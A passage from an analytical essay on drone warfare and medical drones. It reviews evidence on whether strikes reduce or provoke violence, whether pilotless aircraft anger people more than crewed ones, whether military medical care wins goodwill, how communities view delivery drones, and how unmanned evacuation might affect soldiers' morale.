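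The studies also measure several effects at once. Drones can frighten militants into hiding, kill experienced organisers, split groups into smaller, wilder ones, and anger the public. The first two effects should reduce attacks and the last two should increase them, and the balance could easily differ between months or districts. Only the public's anger belongs to the hearts-and-minds objection, and counts of attacks can't separate it from the other effects.

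The evidence that violence falls in the short term near the strikes is fairly good because it comes from more than one method. The evidence that it rises elsewhere is weaker but can't be dismissed. Nobody has a reliable count of recruits. Butt points out that the effects could take decades to appear, as they did after the CIA backed Afghan fighters in the 1980s.

### Whether the missing pilot makes a difference

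Crewed bombing has angered people too. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke note that the South Vietnamese government lost control in areas that American aircraft bombed, while the communist insurgents gained influence. In Afghanistan, Jason Lyall and colleagues surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages and found that people harmed by NATO forces became less supportive of NATO and more supportive of the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did little to increase support for NATO. The results, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2013, cover harm of all kinds, including from ground troops.

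No published study seems to have asked people living under air strikes to compare the same strike from a crewed aircraft and a drone. The closest is another study by Lyall, of air strikes in Afghanistan, most of which came from crewed aircraft. He found that insurgent attacks rose after air strikes in general. For drone strikes alone, he still estimated an increase, but it was statistically insignificant in five of six models, as Johnston and Sarbahi report. Drones might provoke fewer attacks than crewed aircraft, or there might have been too few drone strikes to tell.

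Evidence from Pakistan can't settle whether people respond differently to drones than to crewed aircraft, because the United States flew no regular crewed strikes there. This makes the effects of drone strikes easier to measure but rules out a comparison with American jets. Residents could, however, compare drones with Pakistani jets. Farhat Taj, a researcher from the region, has argued since 2010 that many residents preferred drones to the Pakistani army's bombing and shelling, which destroyed far more homes. If Taj is right, they cared more about who was hit than about whether the aircraft had a pilot.

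People on the ground may also not know that a drone was involved in an attack. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed a convoy through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan and wrongly concluded that it was carrying Taliban fighters. Crewed helicopters then fired on it. The US Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Survivors who saw the helicopters would reasonably have blamed their pilots, though the drone crew made the original mistake.

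Drones can stay overhead all day, and the fear this causes seems specific to them. The philosopher van der Linden notes in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016) that their constant presence terrifies people who are never hit and interferes with their daily lives. In *Living Under Drones* (2012), which Stanford and New York University researchers based on more than 130 interviews, people described avoiding gatherings and keeping children home from school. The interviewees were not a cross-section of the population, since they included many victims and witnesses whom a legal charity had helped to find. A crewed aircraft that circled for 20 hours might be just as frightening, but air forces rarely have the crews or fuel to do this.

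Using unmanned aircraft can also look like contempt or cowardice to people on the ground. In *Wired for War* (2009), Peter Singer recounts that a Lebanese newspaper editor told him people saw sending machines to fight them as a sign of fear. General Stanley McChrystal, a former commander of the war in Afghanistan, told Reuters in 2013 that drones were "hated on a visceral level", even by people who had never seen one. Both men knew the region well, but these are impressions, and a survey experiment that varied only the type of aircraft would test them better.

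### Whether military medical care wins goodwill

In the first nine months of 2011, forward medical helicopters in Afghanistan moved 5,950 NATO patients and 2,377 civilians, according to the NATO research group's 2012 report on safe unmanned evacuation. Civilian totals can include foreign contractors, so the number of Afghans may have been lower. Even so, many Afghans probably had their closest contact with foreign troops as patients.

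Nobody seems to have surveyed those patients or their villages about the flights, so the evidence comes from other kinds of military medicine, and it is mixed. During the Vietnam War, American medics held day clinics in villages and gave tens of millions of treatments. The physician and historian Robert Wilensky, in *Military Medicine to Win Hearts and Minds* (2004), found little evidence that the clinics won lasting support. He thought they might even have harmed the South Vietnamese government by drawing attention to what it could not provide.

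The best evidence in favour comes from the earthquake that killed more than 70,000 people in northern Pakistan in October 2005. American Chinook helicopters brought supplies and carried out the injured, and US Army doctors ran a field hospital. Four years later the economists Tahir Andrabi and Jishnu Das surveyed the area for *In Aid We Trust* and found that trust in foreigners fell by about six percentage points for every ten kilometres from the fault line. Trust in local people showed no such pattern. Villages near the fault had received more foreign aid and seen more foreigners, and the data can't fully separate the effects of the two.

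Goodwill from the earthquake seems to have stayed local. Across Pakistan, 23% of people had a favourable view of the United States in spring 2005, 27% in 2006 and 15% in 2007, according to Pew figures collected by Butt. Goodwill is also unusually easy to earn through earthquake relief, because the helpers did not cause the injuries. Twelve survivors of the Uruzgan attack went by air to military hospitals, where the forces that had fired on them gave them emergency treatment. Probably few of them felt grateful.

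Medical aid may not need foreign staff to reduce violence. Travers Child compared NATO-funded projects across Afghanistan in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2019 and found that health projects reduced violence while education projects seemed to provoke it. Many health projects paid for buildings and supplies and did not have foreign doctors treat patients. That is mildly encouraging for medical drones, though a new clinic is useful for years and a drone flight lasts only minutes.

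A pilotless ambulance might damage goodwill less than critics fear, since a wounded civilian spends perhaps half an hour with the flight crew and days or weeks with hospital staff. Families could be harder to reassure. A crewed helicopter can take a parent along with an injured child, and a medic can at least try to explain where they are going. A one-person capsule such as StarGate would take the child away alone. Near a front line, though, the choice is often between a drone and no rescue, and in that case the drone would not be replacing a visible crew.

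### How communities see medical drones

Surveys of communities with delivery drones are fairly positive. *Insights Before Flights* (Truog and colleagues, 2020) described reactions to medical flights in Malawi, Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Dominican Republic. People generally welcomed the drones once organisers had explained them, and worried about safety and spying when organisers had not. The organisations that fly the drones often run this kind of research, so respondents who hope the service will continue have a reason to answer favourably. In a 2020 study, Sedig and colleagues interviewed people in rural Ontario about drones carrying defibrillators. They mostly liked the idea, but many did not know what a defibrillator was.

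These were places where people had little reason to associate drones with attacks. Aid workers are much more doubtful about using drones in war zones. When the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action surveyed nearly 200 of them in 2016, 60% thought drones could help in disasters. But 40% said that humanitarian organisations should never use them in armed conflicts, while 41% would consider it. In 2014 aid groups in eastern Congo objected when the UN peacekeeping force offered to share its surveillance drones for relief work. They feared that armed groups would mistake aid workers for spies if they used the same aircraft as the peacekeepers.

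Fear of drones can also keep human rescuers away. *Living Under Drones* reports that one humanitarian organisation in North Waziristan made its staff wait six hours before going to the site of a strike, in case of a second one. A medical drone in such a place would look and sound much like the drone that had caused the injuries. In Kherson, in southern Ukraine, Russian operators have used small drones to hunt civilians, which a UN commission of inquiry called a crime against humanity in 2025. People there have good reason to run from any drone, even one with medical markings.

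Kaduna State in northern Nigeria would be a good place to study how people respond to both medical and military drones. Zipline has delivered medical supplies there since 2022, and in December 2023 a Nigerian army drone mistakenly killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri. No known survey has measured whether the attack changed how people see the delivery flights. Zipline's aircraft drop packages by parachute at health centres and do not land among villagers. This probably makes the flights easier to accept, because patients deal with a nurse they know and may never see the drone up close.

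### Whether soldiers believe someone will come

Soldiers also need to trust the aircraft that collects them. When Robert Gates set his one-hour limit for evacuations in Afghanistan, some military medical officials told him that the statistics did not justify it. Gates recalled in his memoir, *Duty* (2014), that he had considered it from the point of view of a soldier who had just been shot and wanted the helicopter as fast as possible. He thought troops who had come to expect that speed in Iraq should have it in Afghanistan too.

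Commanders have long believed that soldiers fight better when they expect rescue. This is plausible, but no one has measured well how much evacuation times affect morale, let alone the effect of replacing a crew with a drone. A study would have to separate the effect of rescue from the effects of leadership, recent losses and the other problems of a unit that can't evacuate its wounded.

Unmanned rescue could either reassure soldiers or discourage them. Soldiers in Ukrainian positions that ground vehicles can't reach know that a wounded man may wait weeks for rescue, so a drone that sometimes gets through gives them a better reason for hope than a helicopter that never flies. But in an army used to crewed ambulances, soldiers might see the change as a sign that their commanders will no longer risk anyone for them. A crew's willingness to come under fire reassures soldiers in a way that a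 cheap machine can't easily match.

Reliability may matter more than either. If an army promises evacuation by drone and then cancels half the flights because of jamming, soldiers will soon trust the promise less. Keeping quiet about losses could also backfire the first time soldiers learn from a rumour that a drone has gone down with someone inside.
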